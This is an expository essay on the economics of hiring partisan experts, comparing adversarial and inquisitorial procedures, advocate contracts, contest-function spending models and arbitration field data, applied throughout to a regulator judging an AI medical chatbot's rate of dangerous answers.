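# Incentive effects of hiring partisan experts in adversarial evaluation of AI systems

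## Partisan experts and the people who must decide between them

Courts, arbitrators and regulators often have to rule on technical questions that they cannot answer themselves. In many of these disputes, the answers come from partisan experts, whom one side chooses and pays because it wants a particular decision. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how such hiring affects the two sides' spending, the evidence they find and the quality of the ruling. Most of that work concerns lawsuits and arbitration. A newer application is the testing of AI systems, where developers and their critics can each pay for evaluations of the same product and bring the results to an official who must act on them.

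Suppose a developer sells a medical chatbot, and a critic, such as a patients' organisation, wants it off the market because it gives too many dangerous answers. A regulator must decide whether it stays on sale. The true rate of dangerous answers is 10%, but nobody involved knows this. The developer hires an expert, who runs some tests and reports 5%. The critic hires another, who reports 16%. Both experts may be honest, because competent people can choose different test questions and disagree about when poor advice becomes dangerous.

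The developer and the critic are the commissioning parties, and each selects and pays an expert. The regulator is the decision-maker and must choose after hearing both experts. The regulator hopes to learn the rate from them, but each expert's fee, and probably the next contract, come from a party that wants the rate to look low or high.

### Procedures, accuracy and equilibrium

Under an adversarial procedure, the developer and the critic gather and present the evidence, and the regulator decides based on what they present. Under an inquisitorial procedure, the regulator has its own staff or a neutral laboratory test the chatbot. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, makes the same distinction for an arbitrator, who can either investigate or ask the two sides to make their cases. Lawyers associate adversarial procedure with England and the United States and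 inquisitorial procedure with continental Europe. Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, traces the distinction to twelfth-century law, where it concerned who could start a case, a private accuser or the court itself. It later came to describe who looks for the facts.

Real systems mix the two. European judges rely heavily on the parties for evidence, and American judges have powers of inquiry that they seldom use. Parisi therefore treats the choice as a sliding scale of how much weight the judge's own findings carry relative to those of the parties. A regulator who reads both reports and then has an assistant put 200 questions to the chatbot is somewhere in the middle.

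Accuracy is how close decisions come to what full information would support. It depends on both bias, which is the average error in one direction, and variance, which is how widely the estimates scatter. Suppose the chatbot's true error rate is 10% and the regulator hears the case many times. If the regulator always concluded that the rate was 7%, the estimates would have a bias of three percentage points and no variance. If half the hearings ended at 5% and half at 15%, the estimates would have no bias but a large variance. The usual statistical score adds squared bias to variance, which gives 9 for the steady regulator and 25 for the erratic one. A lower score means less error in the estimates, but it doesn't always mean better decisions. If the rule were to withdraw any medical chatbot with a rate above 8%, the steady regulator would get this case wrong every time and the erratic one only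 half the time.

Suppose a favourable ruling is worth $1 million to the developer and the same to the critic (economists call this sum the stakes), and each decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to add a second expert for $100,000. Equal teams have an even chance, while a side with two experts against one wins 70% of the time. Leaving aside the cost of the first expert, each side expects $500,000 if both have one expert. A side that alone adds a second expects $700,000 less the fee, or $600,000, so both sides add one. Each then expects $400,000, which is $100,000 less than if both had stopped at one. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, because a side that dropped its second expert would expect only $300,000.

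### Auditors, red teams and other neighbours

Auditing resembles partisan expertise in that the company under examination pays the auditor, just as it pays its own expert. But the company is paying the auditor for a certificate, which is valuable only if outsiders believe the auditor would sometimes refuse to grant it. This gives the auditor a reason to be strict despite wanting to please the client. That reason is not always strong enough, and an auditor whom the developer picked for leniency is effectively a partisan expert.

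An in-house red team is a group that the developer pays to attack its own system and find faults before anyone else does. Here the developer wants to hear about the faults so that it can fix them. A red team that caught the chatbot giving dangerous answers 10% of the time would have done its job. The incentives change if the developer later sends the regulator only the flattering parts of the team's work.

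A neutral appointed expert works for the decision-maker. In American federal courts, Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a trial judge appoint one, so that the judge need not depend entirely on the parties' experts. "Neutral" refers to who chooses and pays the expert, who can still be careless or already hold strong opinions.

In AI safety research, debate is a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, usually a human, who rewards the more convincing one. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Debate is set up like a trial, but nobody hires the debaters. Whoever runs the procedure trains both and sets their rewards, so neither has a client to please.

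### Tullock against Posner

The best-known dispute over the two procedures is between Gordon Tullock and Richard Posner. Tullock, an economist with a law degree, favoured the inquisitorial procedure, while Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, defended the adversarial one.

Tullock and Posner both held that a good procedure keeps down the combined cost of making wrong decisions and of reaching decisions. Posner (1999), in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence*, gives a simple version in which x pieces of evidence produce the right answer with probability x/(x + 1). The search should stop when one more piece of evidence would cost as much as it saves in expected losses from error. If society has S at stake and each piece of evidence costs c, that happens at x = √(S/c) − 1. So if a wrong ruling on the chatbot would cost society 100 times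 as much as one test, the regulator should run nine tests and would be right 90% of the time. If it would cost 400 times as much, the regulator should run 19 tests and would be right 95% of the time. This calculation assumes that whoever runs the search cares about the right answer and also pays for the search. Tullock and Posner disagreed about who comes closest to meeting both conditions.

Tullock set out an early version of his case against adversarial trials in *On the Efficient Organization of Trials* (1975). Zywicki (2007) quotes its central calculation in full in *Gordon Tullock's Critique of the Common Law*. Suppose each side in an adversarial trial supplies 45% of the resources and the government supplies 10%. One side is in the wrong, so 45% of the effort goes into misleading the court and 55% into informing it. In an inquisitorial trial, suppose the government supplies 90% and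 the parties 5% each. Then 95% of the effort goes into informing the court, and Tullock expected fewer mistakes.

The percentages are assumptions, and Tullock admitted that his belief in the accuracy of European courts was "more a matter of feeling" than of statistics. The accounting also fits a yes-or-no dispute better than it fits the chatbot case, because both sides there put some of their effort into distortion. If 10% is too high a rate for a medical product, the critic is in the right, yet the critic paid for a report of 16%.

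Tullock's argument about cost is stronger. He saw litigation as a form of rent-seeking, the economists' term for spending money to capture existing wealth instead of creating more. Parisi, Luppi and Guerra (2017) explain in *Gordon Tullock and the Virginia School of Law and Economics* that the parties are fighting over a fixed sum, so whatever one gains the other loses. A dollar that helps the developer's case hurts the critic's by the same amount, so the critic spends another dollar in response and the two cancel, as in an arms race. Tullock called the experts in such a contest "expert witness-lobbyists". Charles Rowley, who edited Tullock's *Law and Economics* (2005), concludes from the essays that a party that believes it is in the wrong has a strong reason to spend more, because it gains from anything that makes an accurate judgment less likely. An investigating judge, by contrast, has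 to sit through all the evidence, and Tullock thought this would teach judges to call only the witnesses worth hearing.

Ordover and Weitzman gave an early reply in *On the Efficient Organization of Trials* (1977). They quoted a passage calling the opposing party "indispensable" because a judge sees the whole truth most easily when rival claims stand side by side. The direct exchange followed in 1988, when Tullock defended the Napoleonic Code and Posner answered in *Comment*. According to Parisi's summary, Posner argued that the people who bear the costs and benefits of a case should shape it, and that handing the search to judges would enlarge the public sector. He doubted that it would improve the results.

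Posner's 1999 article argues that judges have little incentive to investigate thoroughly. Outsiders can hardly tell a good finding of fact from a bad one, so judges get little credit for digging and little blame for stopping early. Experience can make this worse. A judge who has heard many similar cases may begin with odds of 100 to 1 that the defendant is guilty. Evidence that favours the defendant by 8 to 1 only lowers those odds to 12.5 to 1, so the judge has little reason to listen closely, and once the parties realise this, they have little reason to produce evidence. A regulator who has withdrawn many chatbots in a row could likewise come to pay little attention to evidence in favour of the next one.

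Lawyers whose livelihood depends on winning have a strong incentive to search for evidence that supports their side and for flaws in the other side's evidence. They will search hardest when the stakes are large and the case is close, which is roughly when an error would do the most damage and more evidence could still change the result. Posner adds that the side with the better case can usually find support for it at lower cost. For example, if an AI system answers 10% of questions dangerously, the critic's expert needs on average ten questions to get a dangerous answer.

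Posner acknowledged that rivals can waste money. In one of his examples, a party buys evidence that raises its chance of winning by 1%, and its opponent spends the same amount to cancel the gain, so both have spent money and the odds are unchanged. He thought the example somewhat unrealistic, because a party that foresees the reply will not buy the evidence, and the two can agree to leave it out, an agreement that courts normally enforce. This is less reassuring when the two sides cannot see and answer each other's moves. The developer and the critic each hired a second expert without knowing what the other would do. Without a court to enforce an agreement between them, they may well both keep paying for one.

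Posner's argument also assumes that the parties' own stakes roughly reflect what society loses from a mistake, though he concedes that they can overstate or understate that loss. The chatbot's developer considers its lost sales, but most of the harm from a dangerous answer falls on patients who take no part in the hearing, and the critic can represent them only as far as its budget allows.

Reviewing the dispute, Zywicki agrees with Tullock that adversarial procedure costs more, since countries that use it have more lawyers and more lawsuits. On accuracy, he thinks Tullock assumed too much. A second searcher mostly gets in the way when the truth is easy to find, but when it is hard to find, rivals may turn up facts that a single investigator would miss, especially one who has to do the work of searching and seldom suffers for being wrong. Those extra facts are wasted if the ruling would have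 been the same without them. Zywicki says nobody knows which situation is more common. He puts the burden of proof on the defenders of adversarial procedure because it is more expensive, and he doubts that they have met it. That seems fair as a reading of the theory alone.

Tullock was in the minority. Biser (2014), in *Law-and-economics*, notes that most scholars in the field regard the common law, the judge-made law of English-speaking countries, as efficient. Shughart objects that the error, rent-seeking and corruption Tullock complained of also occur in the continental system.

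Much of the dispute was about juries and doesn't apply when a regulator decides. American administrative agencies already work somewhat like inquisitorial tribunals, since they have expert judges and more control over the evidence than courts do. Posner took the widespread dissatisfaction with these agencies as a sign that the inquisitorial model would not transfer well to the United States. This is weak evidence, because people also complain about jury trials, and Posner attributes much of that to the trials being public.

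By 2014 Posner's view had shifted somewhat. *Posner On Searching Beyond The Record* (Blackman, 2014) reproduces remarks in which he called the adversary system "overrated", though he still did not want to switch to an inquisitorial one. He liked Rule 706, and he did his own research when the lawyers' briefs left his questions unanswered. His colleague Chief Judge Wood objected in a dissent to an experiment that Posner had run in chambers after the lawyers had finished arguing.

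The dispute leaves open how much two rivals will spend, how much of that spending cancels out, and how accurate the decision will be. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the investigator's neutrality and find that neither procedure is always better, so much must depend on what the experts look for and what they choose to report. It is also unclear whether AI evaluation resembles a trial. The theory was developed for litigants, who can usually make the other side hand over documents and answer questions. The chatbot's critic may have no such power, while the developer controls the system that both experts need to test.

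## Why a decision-maker might prefer two partisans to one neutral expert

Posner defended rival searchers because he doubted that judges would search hard enough. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, later made a more exact argument that applies to anyone a decision-maker might hire. They found that when a decision-maker wants evidence on both sides of a question but cannot check how hard anyone has looked for it, hiring two people with opposite goals can be cheaper than hiring one person with no side. This holds even when all of them are honest and the decision-maker only wants to get the decision right.

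Suppose the chatbot is on sale with a prominent warning. The regulator can withdraw it, drop the warning or leave things as they are. Proof of a serious danger would justify withdrawal. Proof of a serious benefit, such as sending people with urgent symptoms to hospital in time, would justify dropping the warning. The warning stays if the regulator has neither proof, and also if it has both, because the two cancel out.

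Looking for either proof takes an evaluator time and effort worth K and succeeds with probability x. This is the chance that there is something to find, multiplied by the chance that a search would find it. If the regulator thinks a serious danger is 80% likely, and a search would uncover an existing danger half the time, then x is 0.4. The chatbot actually gives dangerous answers 10% of the time, but the regulator has to set the pay before knowing that. For simplicity, x is the same for benefits, and success in one search does not change the chance of success in the other.

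The regulator can read the evidence and act on it, but cannot prove to a court how good the evidence was or how hard the evaluator worked. The contract can therefore make payment depend only on the regulator's decision, which anyone can check by seeing whether the chatbot is still on sale.

### The price of a second search

Suppose a search costs K = $12,000 and succeeds with probability x = 0.4. The regulator hires one evaluator to look for dangers, who earns a reward only if the regulator withdraws the chatbot, and another to look for benefits, who earns one only if the regulator removes the warning. The regulator withdraws the chatbot only if the danger search succeeds and the benefit search fails, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A $50,000 reward therefore pays $12,000 on average, just enough to cover the search. An evaluator who doesn't look for dangers never collects it, because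 the regulator won't withdraw the chatbot without evidence of danger. In general, each reward must be K/(x(1 − x)). Each evaluator expects to receive K, so the regulator expects to pay 2K, or $24,000.

Now suppose that one evaluator has to do both searches, and the regulator offers a reward for any change, whether that is withdrawing the chatbot or dropping the warning. An evaluator who looks only for dangers has a 40% chance of earning the reward. Looking for benefits as well raises that chance by only eight percentage points, to 48%, because there is a 24% chance that the second search produces a change after the first fails, but a 16% chance that it undoes one after the first succeeds. The second search costs $12,000, so the reward has to be $150,000 to make those eight points worthwhile. The regulator pays it 48% of the time, so the expected bill is $72,000, or six times the cost of one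 search.

With a reward of w, a single evaluator expects to net 2x(1 − x)w − 2K from doing both searches and xw − K from doing only one. These are equal when w = K/(x(1 − 2x)), which makes the expected bill 2K(1 − x)/(1 − 2x). If x is 0.25, the bill is 3K, or $36,000, compared with $24,000 for two evaluators with opposite goals.

Once x reaches 1/2, no reward is large enough to induce the second search, because that search is at least as likely to lose the evaluator the reward as to earn it. Paying for the status quo as well does not help, because the evaluator can get the status quo by doing nothing.

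The formula favors the single evaluator in one respect, because it assumes the evaluator commits to both searches before seeing either result. An evaluator who finds a danger in the first week is already sure of $150,000. Looking for benefits would cost another $12,000 and carry a 40% chance of losing the reward, so the evaluator stops, whatever the value of x.

The regulator could settle for less information and pay someone to look only for dangers. A reward of $30,000 would be enough, and the regulator would expect to pay only K. But 16% of the time it would withdraw a chatbot that evidence of benefits would have kept on the market. Dewatripont and Tirole assume that such mistakes are harmful enough to justify paying for a search for benefits too.

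### Where the argument could fail

If the regulator could pay for evidence directly, having two evaluators would no longer be an advantage. A contract offering $30,000 for each solid proof, whichever side it supported, would lead one evaluator to do both searches for an expected payment of $24,000. Such a contract might suit some findings from AI testing, such as a dangerous answer that anyone can reproduce, which is fairly easy to describe in advance. A serious benefit is harder to define.

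In *Partisan Advocates*, Kim (2014) extends the analysis to contracts that depend on the information supplied as well as the decision, and finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents, especially when they argue opposite sides. This is probably because partisans already care about the result. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates take a side only because of how they are paid, so they need the full $50,000. An evaluator who valued the chatbot's withdrawal at $20,000 for its own sake would need only $30,000 to look for dangers.

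The saving also depends on a rule that pay cannot fall below zero. Suppose the single evaluator paid the regulator $48,000 up front for the chance to earn the $150,000. The evaluator would have the same incentive to do both searches, and the regulator's expected net bill would fall from $72,000 to $24,000. But 52% of the time the evaluator would lose the $48,000 and receive no pay for its work, and few laboratories would accept those terms. If x is 1/2 or more, even this arrangement does not give the evaluator an incentive to do both searches.

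Another assumption is that nobody can forge or hide evidence. Hiding is not a problem for the two advocates as long as their searches are separate, because someone paid to find dangers never looks for benefits. But in real tests, one search can turn up both. An evaluator who puts 500 medical questions to the chatbot gets the good and bad answers together and can choose which to report. The single evaluator would be tempted too, because one who has found both proofs earns nothing by reporting both and $150,000 by leaving one out. The regulator has at least some protection against hidden evidence when a rival is looking for the missing proof.

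The comparison is less clear when the parties can distort evidence. Emons and Fluet's *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* studies parties who can do this at a cost. In equilibrium, the two parties never both testify. A party testifies when the evidence is strongly in its favour, and neither does when the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected. The paper gives conditions under which the adversarial procedure is better and conditions under which the inquisitorial one is.

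Vaccari (2022) is more favourable to advocacy. It considers an organisation whose members already have the relevant knowledge and can discuss their strategies before anyone consults them. Trying to influence the decision is costly for both the members and the organisation. Under those conditions, "public advocacy" is the only efficient way to organise communication.

In a laboratory experiment, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari compared decisions based on one sender's report with decisions based on private reports from two competing senders. The second sender did not improve the decisions, and competition left the senders worse off. The results give reason to doubt what rivals will report, but they do not directly test Dewatripont and Tirole's argument, which is about getting people to search for information. They also do not test public advocacy, because the reports were private.

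Evaluators may also care about more than money. A conscientious evaluator who did both searches for a flat fee of $24,000 would cost no more than the two advocates, and the regulator would manage only one contract. The argument for advocates is therefore strongest where professional conscience is weak or hard to judge. Tirole's *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993) had already considered officials' careers and the value of giving them a single mission, as well as their pay. Career concerns do not necessarily motivate a neutral evaluator to do both searches. If future clients judge evaluators by whether their work changed anything, someone who proves both a danger and a benefit looks no more useful than someone who found nothing.

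The argument also applies only when there are two questions that an evaluator can research separately and that can each affect the decision. Dangers and benefits fit this fairly well. The original dispute over the chatbot, where one expert reported 5% and the other 16%, fits less well because both experts are measuring the same number. An evaluator hired to estimate that number makes only one search, so the decision-maker does not face the problem of paying for a second, conflicting one.

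Splitting the work can backfire when the findings are useful only in combination. Suppose the regulator would withdraw the chatbot only if dangerous answers were common and patients acted on them, and would drop the warning only if such answers were rare and patients ignored them. If one advocate studies how common dangerous answers are and the other studies whether patients act on them, each needs a favourable finding that only the opponent can supply, so neither has much reason to investigate. A neutral evaluator studying both questions could still hope for a clear result.

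### Letting one side go first

So far, the two advocates have worked at the same time and reported at the end. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) point out in *Sequential Advocacy* that advocates often take turns. For example, in most European countries, spending ministries first make the case for larger budgets, and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. Their explanation is that taking turns can save the decision-maker money.

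Suppose each evaluator can work for up to two months at $12,000 a month, and any discovery becomes known at once. Failure in the first month makes success in the second less likely, because it suggests there may be nothing to find. With the figures used earlier, the chance falls from 40% to 33%. If the danger evaluator succeeds in the first month, the benefit evaluator can no longer get the warning dropped. Another month's work can at most return the regulator to the status quo, and the benefit evaluator will do that work only if they are paid for that outcome.

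Beniers and colleagues show that, to keep both evaluators working, the regulator must offer each one K divided by the second-month chance of success if the status quo survives, and twice that if the evaluator's own side wins. Here those rewards are $36,000 and $72,000, so each evaluator now collects $36,000 even when neither has found anything. On average, each receives $36,000 for work that costs $19,200. Economists call the $16,800 difference a rent, a payment beyond the cost of the work. The regulator's expected bill for the pair is $72,000.

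If the decision-maker planned to write a new contract after the first discovery, both evaluators would expect this and put off their work until the second month. Bringing in a third evaluator for that month would prevent the delay, but it could still be the worse choice if the original evaluator's first month of work had made the second more productive.

If the evaluators take turns, the danger evaluator works in the first month and the benefit evaluator in the second. The danger evaluator again earns $50,000 if the regulator withdraws the chatbot. The benefit evaluator earns $30,000 for restoring the status quo if the first search found proof of danger, or for getting the warning dropped if it did not. Because the regulator knows the first result, the final decision shows whether the second search succeeded, so paying for the decision amounts to paying for the evidence. The rents disappear,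 and the expected bill is back to $24,000.

The saving comes partly from doing less research. Each question gets one month of work instead of two, and the chance of uncovering a given proof is 40% instead of 60%. Giving the evaluators two months each, one after the other, restores the 60% chance. That costs $43,200, including a rent of $2,400 each, because pay has to be high enough to keep them working through the less promising second month. The total is still well below $72,000, but the regulator has to wait four months for a decision instead of two. The delay matters when a medical product is on sale, because patients go on receiving dangerous answers in the meantime.

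### Who writes the contracts

All these calculations assume that the regulator writes both contracts and pays both evaluators. This assumption matters most for real disputes, and it is often false. In most lawsuits, and in the original dispute over the chatbot, each side hires its own expert and decides how much to spend. In the calculations, the regulator chooses $50,000 because that is just enough to pay for one search, and it offers both sides the same sum because it wants both questions answered. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates also work for the decision-maker, though each is paid to look for evidence for one side.

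Some of the case for advocacy still holds after this change. In a chapter of the dissertation *Essays on communication games with multiple informants*, Kim finds that when evidence takes effort to collect but can be verified, the decision-maker expects to make fewer errors under the adversarial procedure than under the inquisitorial one. The advocate who carries the burden of proof has more to gain from information than an impartial decision-maker does, and so works harder to get it. In Kim's analysis, this extra effort outweighs the advocates' incentive to distort. Shin also favours the adversarial procedure, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the two parties.

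Kim (2015), in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony*, describes a trade-off. A litigant will sometimes pay for an expert when a judge would find it too expensive to appoint one. But for the same amount of expert advice, the judge does better with experts the court chooses.

Total spending does not stay as low as 2K. If dropping the warning is worth $1 million to the developer, a search that gives it a 24% chance of getting the warning dropped is worth $240,000 and costs only $12,000. The developer has good reason to keep buying searches, and the critic may respond by buying more too, so their spending no longer depends on what the regulator needs to know.

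The regulator also can't count on hearing from both sides. Suppose the critic is a small patients' organisation that can offer its evaluator only $20,000 for a withdrawal. With the developer also searching, that offer is worth $4,800 on average, so nobody will do $12,000 of work for it. Nobody then searches for dangers, and the chance that a single search by the developer gets the warning dropped rises from 24% to 40%, even though one answer in ten is dangerous.

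## How much each side spends, and whether the spending cancels out

When the developer and the critic set their own budgets, each has to guess what the other will spend, because the value of one more test depends on how strong the opposing case will be. Economists describe the problem with a contest function, a formula that turns the merit of a case and each side's spending into a probability of winning. A common version is

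p = F·x^r / (F·x^r + (1 − F)·y^r)

Here p is the critic's chance of winning, and the critic spends x while the developer spends y. F is the merit of the critic's case, meaning the critic's chance of winning when both sides spend the same. The exponent r measures how strongly spending affects the outcome. If r is 0, spending has no effect, and if r is 1, a critic who doubles its spending doubles its odds of winning.

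If the rule is again to withdraw any medical chatbot with a rate above 8%, the critic is right, and F might be 0.8. A regulator who heard two equally well-funded sides would then withdraw the chatbot four times out of five.

### What two equal rivals will spend

Let the ruling be worth V to each side. If the critic spends 1% more, its chance of winning rises by r·p(1 − p) percentage points. The critic therefore keeps adding money until x = r·V·p(1 − p), where the last dollar just pays for itself. The developer's chance of winning is 1 − p, and an extra 1% of spending raises it by the same amount, so the developer also stops at r·V·p(1 − p). Since x and y are equal, they drop out of the contest function and leave p = F. The equilibrium is

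x = y = r·V·F(1 − F), with p = F

*Standards of Proof and Civil Litigation* (Guerra, Luppi and Parisi, 2019) reaches the same result in different notation, starting from a formula that goes back to Tullock. Both sides spend money, but the critic wins exactly as often as it would have if each had spent the same small sum.

If a ruling is worth V = $1 million and r is 1, each side spends $250,000 in an even case, where F is 0.5. Together they spend half the value of the ruling, and each expects to net $250,000. If F is 0.8, each side spends $160,000. The critic still wins 80% of the time and expects to net $640,000, while the developer expects to net $40,000. Spending is highest in close cases, where Posner expected lawyers to search hardest, because F(1 − F) is largest when F is 0.5.

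In the even case, the two sides would be better off if they agreed to spend 1 each, since each would then expect to net 49. But if the developer spends 1, the critic does best by spending 9, which gives it a 90% chance of winning and an expected net of 81. The developer's best reply to 9 is 21, and the critic's best reply to 21 is about 25, which is where both sides settle.

The standard of proof affects how much each side spends because it affects which cases are close. Guerra and colleagues include it in their formula, with illustrative values for the usual legal standards. With those values, a plaintiff who would win 98% of the time under a "more likely than not" standard can have only an even chance under a "clear and convincing" one. If V is 100 and r is 1, each side's spending rises from about 2 to 25. A regulator that demanded very strong proof before withdrawing a product could turn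 a clear case into a close and expensive one, though it would also make some weak cases too hopeless to spend much on.

### How decisive the spending is

Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, judge lawsuits by two criteria: how closely the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's true fault, and how much the two sides spend in total. They find that both depend on how decisive effort is relative to fault, which r measures in the contest function above. In the 80% case, lowering r from 1 to 0.5 halves each side's spending from 16 to 8, and the critic still wins as often.

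One side may outspend the other because it has more at stake, and a low r also limits how much this changes the result. If the critic is right but the developer spends twice as much, the critic's chance of winning falls from 80% to 74% when r is 0.5, to 67% when r is 1, and to 50% when r is 2, where the extra spending cancels out the whole advantage of being right.

When r is high, the two sides' combined spending can equal the entire prize. In an even case with r = 2, each side spends 50 and expects to net nothing. Above a certain r, the formula no longer describes an equilibrium, because the weaker side would do better to spend nothing. If F is 0.8, this happens once r exceeds 1.25. At r = 1.5, for example, the developer would spend 24 for a 20% chance of winning 100.

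*Search Contests* (2026) reaches a similar result for rivals who pay for one search at a time. In its equilibrium, the rivals' total expected spending on searches equals the prize, and each expects to net zero. With two rivals, a prize of 100 and searches that cost 1 each, each rival expects to make 50 searches. If the price of a search falls to 0.5, each expects to make 100 searches and spend as much as before. Cheap tests, such as automated questions to a chatbot, would therefore not necessarily make a dispute cheaper.

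The regulator can reduce both sides' spending by running some of the tests itself. In Parisi's sliding-scale model, each party spends 25 in a dispute worth 100 if the regulator relies entirely on the parties' evidence. If the regulator's own tests carry 40% of the weight, each party spends 15, because the parties' evidence now affects only 60% of the outcome. Closer scrutiny of the parties' reports has a similar effect. If scrutiny reduced the value of their evidence by a further fifth, each party's spending would fall from 15 to 12.

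These savings must be weighed against the cost of the regulator's tests. Parisi adds the court's costs to those of the parties, compares the total with the benefit of accurate decisions, and finds that the best system is probably a mixture of the two procedures. In his model, judges try to do what is best for society, an assumption Posner doubted.

### Lawyers in New Jersey

The best field evidence on whether spending cancels out comes from pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police officers and firefighters, who could not legally strike. From 1978 to 1995, if the two sides could not agree, each normally submitted a final offer, and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two. Both sides received the same list of seven arbitrators, struck out three names each and ranked the rest. This made it hard for an arbitrator who openly favoured unions or employers to get work.

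*Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) compares 814 of these cases by which sides had a lawyer. In the table, a is how much a lawyer moves the expected pay award when the other side has none, and x is now the lawyer's fee. The payoffs are relative to a case where neither side has a lawyer. For simplicity, both sides have the same a and x.

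| Who had a lawyer | Cases | Employer won | Employer's payoff | Union's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 61 | 41% | 0 | 0 |
| Union only | 253 | 19% | −a | a − x |
| Employer only | 79 | 71% | a − x | −a |
| Both sides | 421 | 45% | −x | −x |

If a is larger than x, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the developer and the critic with their second experts. The win rates fit this pattern. A lawyer helped a side a great deal when the opponent had none, but the win rate when both sides had one (45%) was not statistically significantly different from the rate when neither did (41%).

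Win rates alone could mislead, because a party with a lawyer might have made a more modest offer. Ashenfelter and colleagues therefore accounted for the offers in the 620 cases where they knew them. They assumed that an arbitrator has a fair raise in mind and picks the nearer offer, which let them convert a better chance of winning into a change in pay. A union's lawyer had the same effect as increasing the arbitrator's idea of a fair raise by 2.12 percentage points, while an employer's lawyer had the same effect as lowering it by 2.48 points.

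The fees were small compared with the pay at stake, at about $5,000 for the union and up to $15,000 for the employer. Ashenfelter and colleagues estimate that a permanent 1% raise was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer over time. At the lower figure, if either side's lawyer could shift the expected raise by 2.3 percentage points, that shift would be worth $92,000 across a force of 20 officers. A union that alone hired a lawyer would gain that amount for a $5,000 fee. If the town then hired one too, the expected raise would return to its original level, but the union would have spent $5,000 and the town up to $15,000. Neither could safely dismiss its lawyer, because doing so alone would cost it $92,000.

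The estimates of 2.12 and 2.48 are weak evidence that employers' lawyers were better, because the gap between them is smaller than the statistical error in either. Taken literally, they suggest that a town with more than about 20 officers would gain slightly even when both sides had lawyers.

Unions and employers seem to have learned the value of lawyers gradually. *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents* (Ashenfelter and Dahl, 2012) found that both sides used agents in 31% of cases in 1978 and 82% by the end of the period studied. Over the whole period, unions had lawyers in 83% of cases and employers in 62%, which helps explain why employers won 39% of the time. The paper also found that each side's decision to hire did not depend on whether the other had hired, as one would expect if an agent was worth having either way.

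The contest function fits the New Jersey win rates well if a lawyer multiplies a side's odds by a fixed factor. The employer's odds of winning rose about 3.5 times when only the employer had a lawyer, and fell to about a third when only the opponent had one. Employers won 41% of cases when neither side had a lawyer. Applying both factors to those odds predicts a 45% win rate when both sides have lawyers, which matches the actual rate. Adding the percentage-point gains and losses would predict 49%.

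### The same pattern elsewhere

Ashenfelter and colleagues also collected figures from three other kinds of dispute. The last column below shows the results of applying the contest function to them in the same way.

| Outcome | No lawyers | This side only | Opponent only | Both | Both, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union wins a dispute over a dismissal | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% | 66% |
| Mother gets physical custody of a child | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% | 66% |
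| Share of claim awarded to a Pittsburgh plaintiff | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% | 49% |

In each row, having the only lawyer helped. The formula fits the dismissal and custody results well but the Pittsburgh results badly, because plaintiffs there did much better against a represented defendant than it predicts. Even where the formula fits well, the two lawyers' effects may not cancel out. Mothers won custody 10 percentage points less often when both parents had lawyers than when neither did, because a father's lawyer made more difference than a mother's.

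The Pittsburgh figures come from a court arbitration programme for small claims, which were limited to $10,000 at the time of the study, according to RAND's *Simple Justice*. Fees mattered more there than in New Jersey. A plaintiff's lawyer typically took a third of the award, so a plaintiff who hired one against an unrepresented defendant kept about 55% of the claim, less than the 60% available without a lawyer. But against a defendant with a lawyer, hiring one raised the plaintiff's net share from 24% to 43%.

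The defendant had a reason to hire a lawyer whether or not the plaintiff had one. Hiring one cut the award from 60% to 24% of the claim if the plaintiff had no lawyer, and from 82% to 65% if the plaintiff did. On a $10,000 claim, any fee below $1,700 was worth paying either way. So both sides could end up with lawyers even though the plaintiff would have been content without one. An agreement not to hire lawyers might be easier to reach in such disputes than in New Jersey, since only the defendant would be tempted to break it.

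Nobody assigned lawyers at random in any of these disputes. If lawyers turn away weak cases, their clients will win more often even when the lawyers contribute nothing. Ashenfelter and colleagues think this is less of a problem for pay disputes, where a lawyer can strengthen a weak case by persuading the client to make a more reasonable offer. It is a larger problem for custody disputes, because hiring a lawyer may simply reflect that a father wants custody.

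They also cite three studies that offered lawyers to randomly chosen tenants, juveniles in court and people appealing to administrative judges. Those who received offers tended to do better, though the improvement in the appeals was modest. These results support the claim that a lawyer helps the side that has one, but they don't test whether opposing lawyers cancel each other out, because each study offered lawyers to only one side.

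These results are also hard to apply to the chatbot because the agents were mostly lawyers. According to Ashenfelter and Dahl, some in New Jersey were labour specialists, professors or accountants, but they too helped choose the arbitrator and prepare and present the case. The chatbot's experts also run tests, and their findings depend partly on how the chatbot behaves, so the two sides' measurements may cancel out less fully than the efforts of two skilled advocates.

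### Doctors and patients in the laboratory

A laboratory experiment published in 2022 assigned people to procedures, which avoided the problem of who chooses to hire. In it, 234 students in Lausanne played doctors and patients in a malpractice dispute. In each round, a doctor decided whether to pay a random cost of 20 to 90 units for careful treatment, which reduced the chance of harming the patient from 50% to 10%. A harmed patient could claim damages of 100 units.

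At trial, the doctor and the patient each chose how much to spend, and the higher spender won after an adjustment in favour of whoever was in the right. The doctor was in the right if the treatment had been careful, and the patient was if it had not. The adjustment was 20 units in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial version, where it represented a judge who did more of the investigating. Each student played 40 rounds under one of the two procedures and could settle before trial in 20 of them.

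| Result | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted spending per player at trial | 40 | 15 |
| Actual spending, no chance to settle | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Actual spending after settlement talks failed | 74.6 | 50.9 |
| Disputes settled | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Doctors who took care, no chance to settle | 44.6% | 56.0% |
| Doctors who took care, settlement possible | 50.2% | 56.8% |

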